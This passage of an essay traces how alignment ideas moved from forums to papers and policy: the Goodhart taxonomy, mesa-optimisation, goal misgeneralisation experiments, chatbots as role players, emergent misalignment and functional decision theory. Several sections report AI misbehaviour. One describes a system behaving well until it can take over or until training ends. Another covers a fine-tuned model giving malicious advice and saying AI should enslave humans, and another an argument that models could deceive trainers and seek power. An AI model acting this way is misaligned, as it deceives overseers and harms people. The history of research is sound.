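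Matching is essential because the forums contain thousands of posts, many of them casual, and averaging them all would make posts look worse than they are. The count would still miss authors who took an idea from a post but cited a later paper or nothing. Searching for terms that began on the forums, such as "gradient hacking", would catch some of these cases.

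## Machine-learning ideas traced from forum post to paper

A matched count of posts and papers would take a team of researchers months, but several machine-learning ideas already have both informal and formal versions with known dates, so we can see what changed shortly before outsiders began to use them. The order of events can't prove that one caused another, but it can rule out some explanations, such as a journal article creating interest that existed before it was published.

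### Four ways for a measure to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, posted on LessWrong on 30 December 2017, the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed that this happens in at least four ways and illustrated them with basketball. In the regressional case, height helps players, but someone who picks a team by height alone will pass over a brilliant shorter player for a mediocre tall one. In the extremal case, the link between height and skill fails at extreme heights, as with the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk. In the causal case, a person who takes up basketball to grow taller has confused correlation with cause. In the adversarial case, players who know that selectors want height may lie about theirs.

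In the regressional case, suppose that the measure *M* equals the true goal *G* plus independent random noise, and that both *G* and the noise follow bell curves centred on zero. If their variances are *v* and *w*, an option that scores *m* has an expected true value of *m* × *v*/(*v* + *w*). When the noise varies as much as the goal does, an option that scores 10 points above average has an expected true value only 5 points above average. Choosing the top scorer is still the best policy, but its true value will usually be lower than its score.

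The taxonomy became a preprint less than three months later. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), an announcement dated 27 March, Garrabrant wrote that David Manheim had helped to write it up. Manheim, who defended academic publication in the 2023 debate, has since described the rewriting as substantial but clearly worthwhile. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) kept the four categories and changed almost everything around them. It replaced the person doing the choosing with a "regulator" who permits only those states of a system whose measured value is above a threshold. It also split the extremal, causal and adversarial categories into subtypes and related them to older ideas in social science, such as Campbell's law. Its examples were wind gauges that read too low in strong winds and windmills that slow the wind they depend on, instead of basketball players.

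Garrabrant's post used the adversarial category to explain how a superintelligent AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to take over, and it offered advice on reducing each kind of failure. The paper omits both. It mentions AI alignment as one application, alongside public policy and machine learning.

The new version reached at least one audience outside its field. David Manheim's author page on RePEc, an index of economics research, lists a 2019 report on financial regulation that cites the preprint. Isabel Schnabel, who joined the executive board of the European Central Bank the following year, co-wrote the report. As of September 2024, RePEc had counted just five citations in six years, but it can analyse the references of only a minority of the works it lists, and it leaves out most of machine learning.

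The post has no comparable citation count, since academic indexes ignore it and people who want to cite it have to improvise. *Citability of lesswrong and the alignment forum* criticized both sites for not offering a ready-made academic reference, as the mathematics site MathOverflow does. The preprint's five citations therefore show that it spread, but not that it spread further than the post.

Financial economists still probably wouldn't have found the basketball version, or cited it if they had. The preprint used their vocabulary and discussed their problem. It never went through peer review, so any advantage it gained came from its academic form and wider choice of examples. The case supports a weak version of the barrier claim, that writing for outsiders helps, but not the stronger version, that reviewers have to approve the work.

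Machine-learning researchers also later built on the taxonomy. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI optimised language models against an imperfect stand-in for human judgment and measured how a better stand-in rated the results. Its ratings rose at first, then fell as the optimisation continued. They used the taxonomy's four categories to interpret the decline and cited the preprint. But Gao and Hilton knew the alignment community well and could have found the forum post without the preprint.

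### From red doors to missed coins

Garrabrant also wrote, with four colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), about what happens when training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They called such a system a mesa-optimiser and the training process that produces it the base optimiser. Training selects for good results on the training examples, so the system's own goal only needs to match the intended one on those examples.

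Their simplest illustration is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or to look for red objects. Either goal would earn full reward in training, and the difference would appear only in mazes with blue doors and other red objects.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had publicly discussed related worries in 2016. Forum writers had called the systems "optimization daemons", a term that Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace because of its human connotations. The forum series *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Hubinger posted under the name evhub, is dated 31 May 2019, and the preprint followed within two weeks. That gap is too short to separate the effect of the series from that of the preprint. The case does show what academic form achieved for a paper without experiments or reviewers' approval.

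*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments on the failure that the red-door example describes. The conference version, published in 2022, stated that no previous academic work had focused on this failure, which suggests that earlier informal discussion of it had little influence on academics. Researchers have an interest in stressing that their work is new, but the paper carefully cited the earlier discussions, most of which were forum posts or unreviewed papers.

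The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the trained agent still dodged obstacles expertly but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. It had kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the problem much less common.

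A second test closely resembled the red-door example. An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In a third test, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained where keys were scarce. When there were more keys than it could use, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

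Two of the designs came from posts on the Alignment Forum. Matthew Barnett described the keys and chests in September 2019, and Hubinger suggested a version of the maze in 2020. Langosco and colleagues cited both posts, and ICML, a leading conference, still accepted the paper.

The paper's terminology and team changed between the first preprint, in May 2021, and the conference in July 2022. Two of the team presented it at ICML in 2021 as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the forum's term for the problem. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, proposed "goal misgeneralization", which tied the problem to existing machine-learning research on how systems perform on data unlike their training data. David Krueger joined after the first preprint and contributed heavily to the writing, about a year before he published his complaint that alignment researchers didn't write papers.

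Krueger also proposed a formal definition. An observer compares two explanations of a system's behaviour, one in which it pursues some goal and one in which it is a device that follows fixed responses. The system's goal has misgeneralised if the goal explanation makes the behaviour more probable and the system still earns little of the intended reward. On a grid small enough for the team to calculate the probabilities, an agent that headed for the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of pursuing a goal, compared with about 7% for one that got stuck. The team admitted that the calculation quickly becomes impossible for large systems.

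Academic readers thus received a clearer but narrower idea than forum readers had. Langosco and colleagues say that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". An agent can run to the right in CoinRun without searching internally for ways to achieve anything. Hubinger and colleagues also worried about a system that understands its training well enough to behave until training ends, and nothing in CoinRun resembles that. Outsiders who cite goal misgeneralisation are accepting a claim about faulty learning, and may still reject the original argument.

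The frequent renaming probably slowed uptake by itself. Between 2016 and 2022, writers called this group of problems "subsystem reasoning", "optimization daemons", "inner optimizers", "inner alignment", "mesa-optimization" and "objective robustness" before some of them settled on "goal misgeneralization". Anyone who searched for only one of these terms would have missed much of the discussion. The final name came from Shah, who was advising the team, and not from an anonymous reviewer.

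That detail also limits what we can learn from the case about outsiders. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment and confirmed the result. They also found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins throughout it. Shah had taken part in the first project, so the paper is not an example of independent uptake by a famous laboratory. The original team had been brought together by AI Safety Camp, a programme that organises small research projects. The people who turned the red-door example into an experiment already thought that it mattered.

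### Chatbots as role players

In September 2022 a pseudonymous writer called janus posted "Simulators" on LessWrong. Janus argued that a language model trained to continue text learns to imitate whatever could have produced that text, including many kinds of people, and that people were wrong to treat the model as an agent with goals. On this view the model resembles a physics engine, and the characters in its output resemble the objects it simulates. A character can have goals and tell lies even if the model has no goals of its own.

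Almost nine months later, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) presented a similar idea in academic form, proposing that we describe a chatbot as playing a part. Murray Shanahan worked at DeepMind and Imperial College London, and the other two belonged to EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online community of volunteers. The three posted the preprint on 25 May 2023, and *Nature* published the article on 8 November.

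One example that Shanahan and colleagues use is the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a chatbot can answer just as consistently without having chosen an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different one each time, and each will fit the earlier answers. The researchers suggest that a chatbot's personality is similar, a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

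The article's reference list credits the forum post "Simulators", naming janus as the author and LessWrong as the place of publication. One of the most prestigious journals in science thus printed a citation to an unreviewed post by a pseudonymous author. Academic authors may usually avoid such citations, but the journal's editors allowed this one.

But the article had a different purpose from the post. Janus was writing for people who worried about powerful AI, and asked which of their arguments about goal-directed agents still applied to language models. Shanahan and colleagues wanted to talk about chatbots without treating them as human. They concentrated on apparent deception and apparent self-awareness, two puzzles that a reader can take up without caring about existential risk.

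Almost everything that could have helped the idea changed between the post and the article. The article added a well-known professor as an author, a famous laboratory's name, peer review and a broader subject. ChatGPT also came out in between, giving millions of people first-hand experience of what the article described. The post was not the only source of the idea, either. McDonell and Reynolds had written about language models as generators of many possible worlds in a 2021 preprint. In December 2022 Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, published a conference paper arguing that language models learn to represent the beliefs and goals of the people whose writing they imitate. Without LessWrong, academics would probably have met some version of this idea at about the same time.

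### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. To their surprise, the model sometimes gave malicious advice, acted deceptively or declared that AI should enslave humans when asked questions that had nothing to do with programming. When the training examples included an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security, the effect went away.

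The team released a preprint and a LessWrong post within days of each other, so this case can't show which of the two attracted readers. But readers took up the work without waiting for peer review. Willison (2025), a software developer with a widely read blog, was already quoting the abstract on 25 February, and the technology site Ars Technica covered the finding that week. By June, researchers at OpenAI had built on the idea with their own study of what happens inside a model when it becomes misaligned in this way.

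The peer-reviewed versions came later. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) appeared at ICML in July. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) extended the work in *Nature* on 15 January 2026, almost eleven months after the preprint. The *Nature* title replaces the coined term with a plain statement of the result, much as Shah's new name had tied objective robustness to something familiar.

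Publication in *Nature* added publicity. The journal's publisher issued a press release, which Scimex, a news service for journalists, carried on its *EXPERT REACTION* page. A reporter who never looks at preprints could have learned of the finding there. The journal version came too late to matter much to researchers, because other groups had been working on the problem for months.

The experiment itself may explain much of this speed. It needed no theory of superintelligence, and its result was startling enough for a headline. Anyone who could pay to train a model could check it, and the team also repeated it on models that anyone can download. Nobody could have done the experiment in 2012, or even in 2019, because no model could yet converse well enough. The barrier claim is mainly about those earlier years, when authors had no such demonstration to publish in any venue.

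### Interpretability without journals

Interpretability is the hardest case to reconcile with the barrier claim, because outsiders adopted informal work on a large scale while it was still informal. In August 2020 a writer using the name nostalgebraist published a LessWrong post about a technique called the logit lens. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and after the last one it converts its internal state into a score for every possible next word. Nostalgebraist applied that final conversion to the earlier layers too. If *h* is the internal state after some layer, *N* the model's final rescaling step and *W* the table that turns states into word scores, the lens calculates *W* · *N*(*h*) and shows which word would score highest if the model stopped there.

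The lens showed a guess forming and improving from layer to layer in GPT-2, an OpenAI model that anyone could download. Many researchers tried it, which took only a few lines of code. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues published a refined version, the tuned lens, after finding that the original was unreliable on some models. In 2024 a group at EPFL, a Swiss university, used the original to test whether a model trained mostly on English works in English internally when it translates between two other languages. In the middle layers, the lens often showed the English word before the correct word in the target language. The paper appeared at ACL, the main conference on language processing, and cited the post.

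Nostalgebraist's post offered a method that worked immediately on a model readers could already use. Most of the usual explanations for successful informal work don't apply, because nostalgebraist gave no institution or real name, the post had no preprint, and no professor took up the idea as a co-author. This is one post among thousands, but it shows that academics can take up work they find useful even when it appears under a pseudonym on a forum.

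Anthropic's work on circuits, the small groups of components inside a model that together carry out one task, also spread widely. In December 2021 and March 2022, its researchers published two long articles on their own website, describing mechanisms including induction heads, which detect that a word has appeared before and predict that whatever followed it last time will follow it again. No independent editor arranged reviews, yet university groups later studied induction heads in other models. Status may explain more in this case. Several of the researchers had worked at OpenAI, where they had published earlier research on circuits in the online journal *Distill*, and Anthropic had money and a growing reputation.

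Money and reputation also shape what others study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, according to Transformer. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe made a similar point more gently in "Mechanistic?", a 2024 workshop paper. They observed that students' need for supervisors and funders' need for people to fund helped draw academics in language processing to the field.

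Saphra and Wiegreffe describe four meanings of "mechanistic". The strictest requires a study to make a claim about what causes a model's behaviour. A looser technical meaning covers any study of a model's internals. The word also refers to a particular community, and more recently it has come to mean interpretability as a whole. They trace the confusion to a divide between that community and the academics in language processing who had studied model internals for years. Some of those academics complain that the newcomers ignore their conferences and reinvent their methods.

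The two groups have some very similar tools. Mechanistic researchers often use activation patching, in which they run a model on two slightly different prompts, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. At NeurIPS in 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues presented a closely related method, causal mediation analysis, and used it to find which parts of a language model produce gender bias.

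Informal publication may well have wasted effort here, since a reviewer who knew the older work could have told a newcomer about it. But the academics were complaining about the opposite of the failure that the barrier claim predicts. Most of the neglected papers were reviewed academic work in standard form, which conferences had indexed and made free to read, yet by the academics' account the newcomers still missed them. Meanwhile, the academics knew the informal work well enough to complain about it. People seem to read what their colleagues read, and peer review did little to carry papers from one group to the other.

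### A post that never became a paper

Every idea traced so far became well known, so the sample is biased. Suppose forum writers publish 1,000 ideas as posts and 100 as papers, and 1% of the posts and 5% of the papers catch on. A historian who looks only at successes will find ten posts and five papers, and may conclude that posts do better, although a paper was five times as likely to succeed. To estimate the effect of venue, we would also need to know about the ideas that failed, and hardly anyone documents those.

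*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) is an example of a post that stayed on the forum. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the mesa-optimisation paper, suggested that robustness has two dimensions. A system in an unfamiliar setting can lose its competence, its goal, both or neither. A robot that falls over has lost its competence, while one that walks well but goes to the wrong house has lost its goal, and the second failure may be more dangerous.

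Alignment writers linked to the post repeatedly over the next few years. Its clearest trace in the academic literature is in the CoinRun paper, where Langosco and colleagues name Mikulik and Hubinger's group as perhaps the first to separate the two kinds of failure explicitly. Researchers who learn the distinction from that paper will naturally cite the paper rather than the post. Mikulik got credit because Langosco and colleagues knew the forum and were careful about sources, and a post from the same year without such readers would have left no trace in the literature.

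Forum votes were a poor guide to which posts would become papers. On 23 June 2021 the CoinRun team published two posts within two minutes of each other, one reporting the experiments and the other discussing terminology. In a later count, the terminology post had 73 points and the experiments post had 63. Barnett's keys-and-chests proposal had 74, more than the results of carrying it out. The differences are small, and votes depend on who is reading. Still, many forum readers already believed in the problem and had less to learn from a demonstration than ICML's reviewers did.

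### What came before wider use

The table compares the dates. The last column lists the changes that came shortly before people outside the original group began to cite or build on an idea.

| Idea | Forum post | Preprint | Reviewed version | What came before wider use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of Goodhart failure | December 2017 | March 2018 | None | Preprint with a new co-author and examples from policy |
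| Mesa-optimisation | May 2019 | June 2019 | None | Preprint, then experiments on a narrower idea |
| Two-dimensional robustness | 2019 | None | None | Credit in the goal misgeneralisation paper |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Test proposed September 2019; results June 2021 | May 2021 | ICML, July 2022 | Experiments, then a new name and an academic co-author |
| Logit lens | August 2020 | None | None | A method that anyone could run |
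| Chatbots as role players | September 2022 | May 2023 | *Nature*, November 2023 | ChatGPT and an established author |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | February 2025 | ICML, July 2025; *Nature*, January 2026 | A striking experiment |

Peer review is the weakest candidate for explaining the uptake of these ideas. The Goodhart taxonomy and the logit lens reached other researchers without a reviewed version, and emergent misalignment was well known before it first appeared at a conference. Journal publication might have been decisive only for role play, but that idea also had a professor's name attached and a public already fascinated by chatbots.

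Ideas written up in academic form have a better record of uptake. Garrabrant's taxonomy reached economists after Manheim helped rewrite it for people who design regulations, and neither fame nor progress in AI easily explains that. The mesa-optimisation preprint is the counterexample. It had definitions, a glossary and more than thirty pages of careful argument, but academics did little with the problem until someone showed them an experiment.

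The wait for that experiment is the best evidence in these histories for the barrier claim. Barnett's proposal was on the forum for twenty months before anyone reported results, and the people who reported them came from inside the community. Weak models can't explain the delay, because CoinRun and the mazes needed only small game-playing agents, which many university groups could have trained in 2019. If Barnett had put the proposal to academics who study how game-playing agents generalise, one of them might have tried it sooner. They might also have ignored it, as researchers ignore most suggestions for further work.

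By 2024 an alignment argument could get through review without new experiments. "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", which Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann released as a preprint in August 2022, argued that systems trained like current ones could learn to deceive their trainers, pursue unintended goals and seek power. Ngo had made an earlier version of the argument in a series of forum posts in 2020. The paper tied it to published findings in deep learning, and ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2024. By then ChatGPT had been out for more than a year, whereas Hubinger and colleagues would have had to persuade reviewers who had never used anything like it.

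## Decision theory, where an academic audience already existed

Philosophers who work on decision theory study how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. They had been debating the relevant cases in journals for forty years when writers on LessWrong joined in. Because they test proposals on imaginary cases, they could not dismiss the new ideas for lack of experiments, as machine-learning academics could with alignment in the 2010s. If they were slow to take up the ideas, neither a missing audience nor the state of AI can explain the delay.

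The LessWrong writers were thinking about AI. The standard theories of choice disagree most sharply about agents that others can copy or predict, and anyone with access to a program can copy it or read its code to predict what it will do.

### Newcomb's problem

The central case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. An agent sees two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice and left. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise put nothing in it.

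Evidential decision theorists treat their own choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Someone who takes one box will find it full with probability 0.99, so their expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Someone who takes both has expected winnings of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theorists therefore take one box, and would do so at any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

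Causal decision theorists judge a choice only by what it causes. The million is either already in the box or it isn't. If the chance that it is there is *q*, taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever *q* is. The statistician Radford Neal defends taking both boxes for any realistic predictor, but he concedes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus.

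A second case seems to favour the causal side. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Causal decision theorists smoke if they enjoy it, since abstaining won't remove a lesion. Evidential decision theorists abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion and so are more likely to get cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single rule that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. In functional decision theory, an agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. Two working calculators will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent is in effect doing the same calculation as she is, so she treats the prediction as changing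 with her choice and takes one box. The lesion doesn't involve her calculation, so she treats it as fixed and smokes.

| Theory | Probability used for each outcome when judging act A | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, both full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Its probability given that I do A | One box | Abstain | Both boxes |
| Causal | Its probability if I were to do A | Both boxes | Smoke | Both boxes |
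| Functional | Its probability if my decision function were to output A | One box | Smoke | One box |

In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a functional decision theorist takes only the box with the million and leaves the $1,000, even though both are visible. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this choice by comparing it to the case of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue him only if he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Many people think he should pay, even though by then he is safe and gains nothing from paying. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two cases have the same structure, since agents who would refuse to pay the driver rarely get rescued, and agents who would take both boxes rarely see the million.

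Functional decision theory grew out of two earlier proposals. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, agents already chose as if they were determining the output of the calculation they run. In updateless decision theory, proposed by the LessWrong writer Wei Dai, an agent picks a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation it might meet, and judges it by the odds before it learned which situation it was in. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails she asks for $100, and on heads she pays $10,000, but only to people who would have handed over the $100 on tails. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails. A timeless agent who has seen tails refuses. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* gives failures like this as the reason the later theories replaced Yudkowsky's.

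### From blog post to journal

Dai's "Towards a New Decision Theory" appeared on LessWrong on 13 August 2009. The next year, Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory in a report of more than a hundred pages, published by his own institute. A later report from the institute, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), listed Dai's post in its bibliography among articles from *Synthese*, *Erkenntnis* and the *Philosophical Review*.

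The academic versions came in 2017. In March MIRI announced *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017), which Soares wrote with Ben Levinstein, a university decision theorist. The two presented the paper, which sets out functional decision theory, at a philosophy workshop in Seattle that May, and Yudkowsky and Soares released their preprint in October. The *Journal of Philosophy* published the final version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) nearly eleven years after Dai's post. In 2017 the pair had written that both standard theories face "fatal counterexamples", but they dropped the word "fatal" from the journal version.

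In 2011 a LessWrong user called djc, whom other members recognised as the philosopher David Chalmers, wrote that he had tried to get colleagues in decision theory to take the timeless and updateless theories seriously. He said the obstacle seemed to be "the lack of a really clear statement of these ideas". When somebody linked to Yudkowsky's report, Chalmers answered that he had already sent it to five of the world's leading decision theorists, and that those who replied "clearly hadn't grasped the main idea". Because they were experts, he blamed the report. Muehlhauser responded that this was one reason he was campaigning to have the community's ideas written in standard form.

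This is about as close to a direct test as the early years offer. A famous colleague had sent the five experts the report, so they did not have to find it in a database or wonder whether it was worth opening. They still couldn't follow it, though Chalmers did not say how many replied, and any who didn't may have put the report aside because nobody had reviewed it.

In February 2017, Chalmers was asked about LessWrong in a Reddit question session, *I'm David Chalmers, philosopher interested in consciousness, technology, and many other things*. He called the theory very interesting but was disappointed that it still lacked a rigorous statement. He added that it hadn't helped that the community's ideas often circulated "in half-baked forms on blogs or in the oral tradition". But he did not object to separate communities, which he thought produce new ideas as well as mistakes and reinventions.

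### A referee explains a rejection

In 2018 Wolfgang Schwarz published *On Functional Decision Theory*, which included much of the referee report he had written for a philosophy journal on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper about the theory. He had recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round of review, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz, who works on decision theory and admired many of Yudkowsky's posts on other subjects, wanted to explain why the theory struggles in academic philosophy. He also thought the theory was wrong, but he treated that as a separate matter because he is rarely convinced by published papers either.

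His most serious complaint about the paper was a missing definition. To compare her options, a functional decision theorist must suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give. Philosophers call this kind of impossible supposition a counterpossible. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false equation, so she could prove that taking both boxes would leave the opaque box empty, that it would leave the box full, and that the box would contain a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares had themselves called the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the theory's "main drawback" compared with causal decision theory. They regarded the problem as technical, noting that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

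Schwarz also thought the paper was poorly connected to existing work. It failed to mention similar proposals by the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher, and it ignored almost all of the detailed formulations of causal decision theory. He objected to the paper's repeated claim that functional agents "outperform" others. Anyone looking at two full boxes does better by taking both. Functional agents do better only if the comparison also counts how often each kind of agent sees a full box, and Schwarz found no neutral reason to compare them that way.

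Schwarz's objection to functional decision theory itself was that it gives "insane recommendations". Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret, and the victim will never face blackmail again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. A functional decision theorist refuses, because people who would refuse rarely attract blackmailers. Schwarz considers this irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

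A commenter replied in 2022 that Schwarz had got the theory wrong, since a functional decision theorist will pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, exposure would cost the victim $100,000, and she approaches only people she expects to pay but misjudges a fraction *e* of them. A policy of paying costs (1 − *e*) × $1 on average, and a policy of refusing costs *e* × $100,000. Refusing is cheaper only if she misjudges fewer than about one person in 100,000, so the commenter was right about most blackmailers. But Schwarz had specified an extremely reliable one, and he replied that there are still cases in which the theory tells people to accept ruin rather than pay a dollar. More precise definitions would not settle that disagreement, and Schwarz admitted that neither side could prove its judgment from neutral premises.

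They also disagreed about what a decision theory is for. Schwarz said that to build a successful agent, he would keep causal decision theory and change what the agent wants, for example by making it care about others or giving it enough pride to defy a blackmailer. The commenter objected that this blurs the line between goals and strategies. He compared thought experiments to the tests programmers run on code, and said functional decision theory passes them all. Schwarz answered that somebody has to decide what counts as passing. He also partly blamed the community for the theory's poor reception, citing "the hubris with which it is usually defended".

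Schwarz wrote that the editors rejected the paper mainly because its presentation was not nearly as clear and accurate as it could have been, not because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders. He knew who had written the paper and may have been biased without realizing it. But his criticisms are specific, and he thought a few more rounds of revision could probably have made it publishable. Leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, so most academics would have been rejected too.

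### How philosophers have used the theory

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, posted the other main critique on LessWrong itself. He was not hostile to the community. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes a choice between two boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, which the agent can see, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. By MacAskill's reading, a functional decision theorist takes the left box and burns to death, because a policy of taking it would almost always have meant no bomb and a saving of $100. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must tell people to take the better option when they are certain of each option's outcome.

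MacAskill also wrote that functional decision theory is less a theory than "a promissory note" without an account of when a prediction depends on a decision in the right way. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor might simply know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She would not be running anything like the agent's calculation, so a functional decision theorist would apparently take both boxes, even though recommending one box was supposed to be a point in the theory's favor.

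Abram Demski of MIRI replied that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because the name was an umbrella term for several theories. He said the updateless version has a clear standard of success, which is to maximize expected value under the beliefs the agent has before it observes anything. By that standard, going left is correct because it almost certainly saves $100 at a negligible risk of death. MacAskill found it striking that the paper never mentioned this standard. People inside the community had a clearer statement of the idea than the one they had submitted to philosophers.

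Schwarz's and MacAskill's critiques both predate the article in the *Journal of Philosophy*, so philosophers did not need a peer-reviewed version to engage. However, they engaged with the 2017 work, which was in academic form, rather than the 2009 forum posts.

The best example of later engagement is Alexander Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, a paper from the 2024 Amsterdam Colloquium. Kocurek, who has written extensively on counterpossibles, thinks the missing account can be supplied. If "my decision algorithm" means the exact function I run, then supposing it has a different output is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. If it means whichever algorithm I happen to run, the supposition is an ordinary one, because I could have run another. The ordinary reading suits most people, because they don't know what algorithm they use. An AI that can read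 its own code may still need to suppose something impossible, and for that case Kocurek adapts existing work on how people reason from impossible premises.

This is the kind of help Chalmers hoped for in 2011, from an expert with the right tools. Kocurek, who remains a causal decision theorist, cites the preprint, the journal article and both blog critiques.

Other researchers have taken up smaller pieces. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) studied how the theory would fare under evolution, and identified its biggest open problem as the lack of any method for detecting the relevant dependencies from data. The preprint came out in the same month as the journal article, so the article is unlikely to have prompted it. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) counts "XOR blackmail" among the field's standard puzzles, alongside Newcomb's problem.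 MIRI researchers devised the puzzle, but philosophers can use it without accepting the theory that came with it. In the puzzle, an honest predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 and explains that she sends such letters only if the recipient's house has termites or the recipient will pay, but not both. Evidential decision theorists pay because paying is evidence that they have no termites, although it can't remove any.

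Informal exchanges have contributed too. In a comment on Schwarz's review, a pseudonymous reader described three identical autopilots that steer a plane by majority vote. If the other two agree, the third can't change the outcome, so a causal decision theorist in its position seems to have no reason to steer properly. Schwarz, who defends causal decision theory, thought the example good enough to develop on his blog as a puzzle for the theory.

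Most of the early difficulty came from missing definitions. Chalmers's correspondents couldn't grasp the idea, and years later Schwarz, in his report, and MacAskill, in his post, pointed to the same gap. Since then, more of the resistance has come from objections to the theory itself. MacAskill wrote that the theory "in any form" would break his rule about choices under certainty, and Kocurek supplied much of what was missing but still wasn't persuaded. None of these critics complained that the work hadn't been reviewed, though Chalmers did blame blogs for letting half-finished ideas circulate.

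Christopher Meacham, an academic philosopher, published a comparable theory, cohesive decision theory, in *Philosophical Studies* in 2010, the year of Yudkowsky's report. Its agents act as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act, and Yudkowsky and Soares list Meacham among those who had explored similar ideas. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) names both the cohesive and functional theories as alternatives that take one box in Newcomb's problem, though Levinstein is not an independent source. Although Meacham's theory appeared in a reviewed article from the start, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* still names the evidential and causal theories as the two most influential. Philosophers seem reluctant to accept theories of this kind wherever they first appear.

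An early submission might still have saved time. Schwarz's list of faults appeared about eight years after Yudkowsky's report, and a referee in 2010 could have written much of it.

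## What policymakers read and cited

Officials can use an idea that hasn't passed peer review, so government documents may record uptake that academic citations miss. These documents sometimes also include reasons for setting an idea aside.

### The White House report of 2016

In 2016 the White House held five public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and received 161 responses to a request for comments. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US government departments, used the results in its report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published that October.

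Its officials described the argument about superintelligent AI, in which machines design better machines until people can no longer understand or control them, with human extinction as the worst outcome. They concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", for two reasons. They agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AI as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks was at least decades away. They also thought the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. That meant dealing with existing security, privacy and safety problems and funding research on longer-term capabilities.

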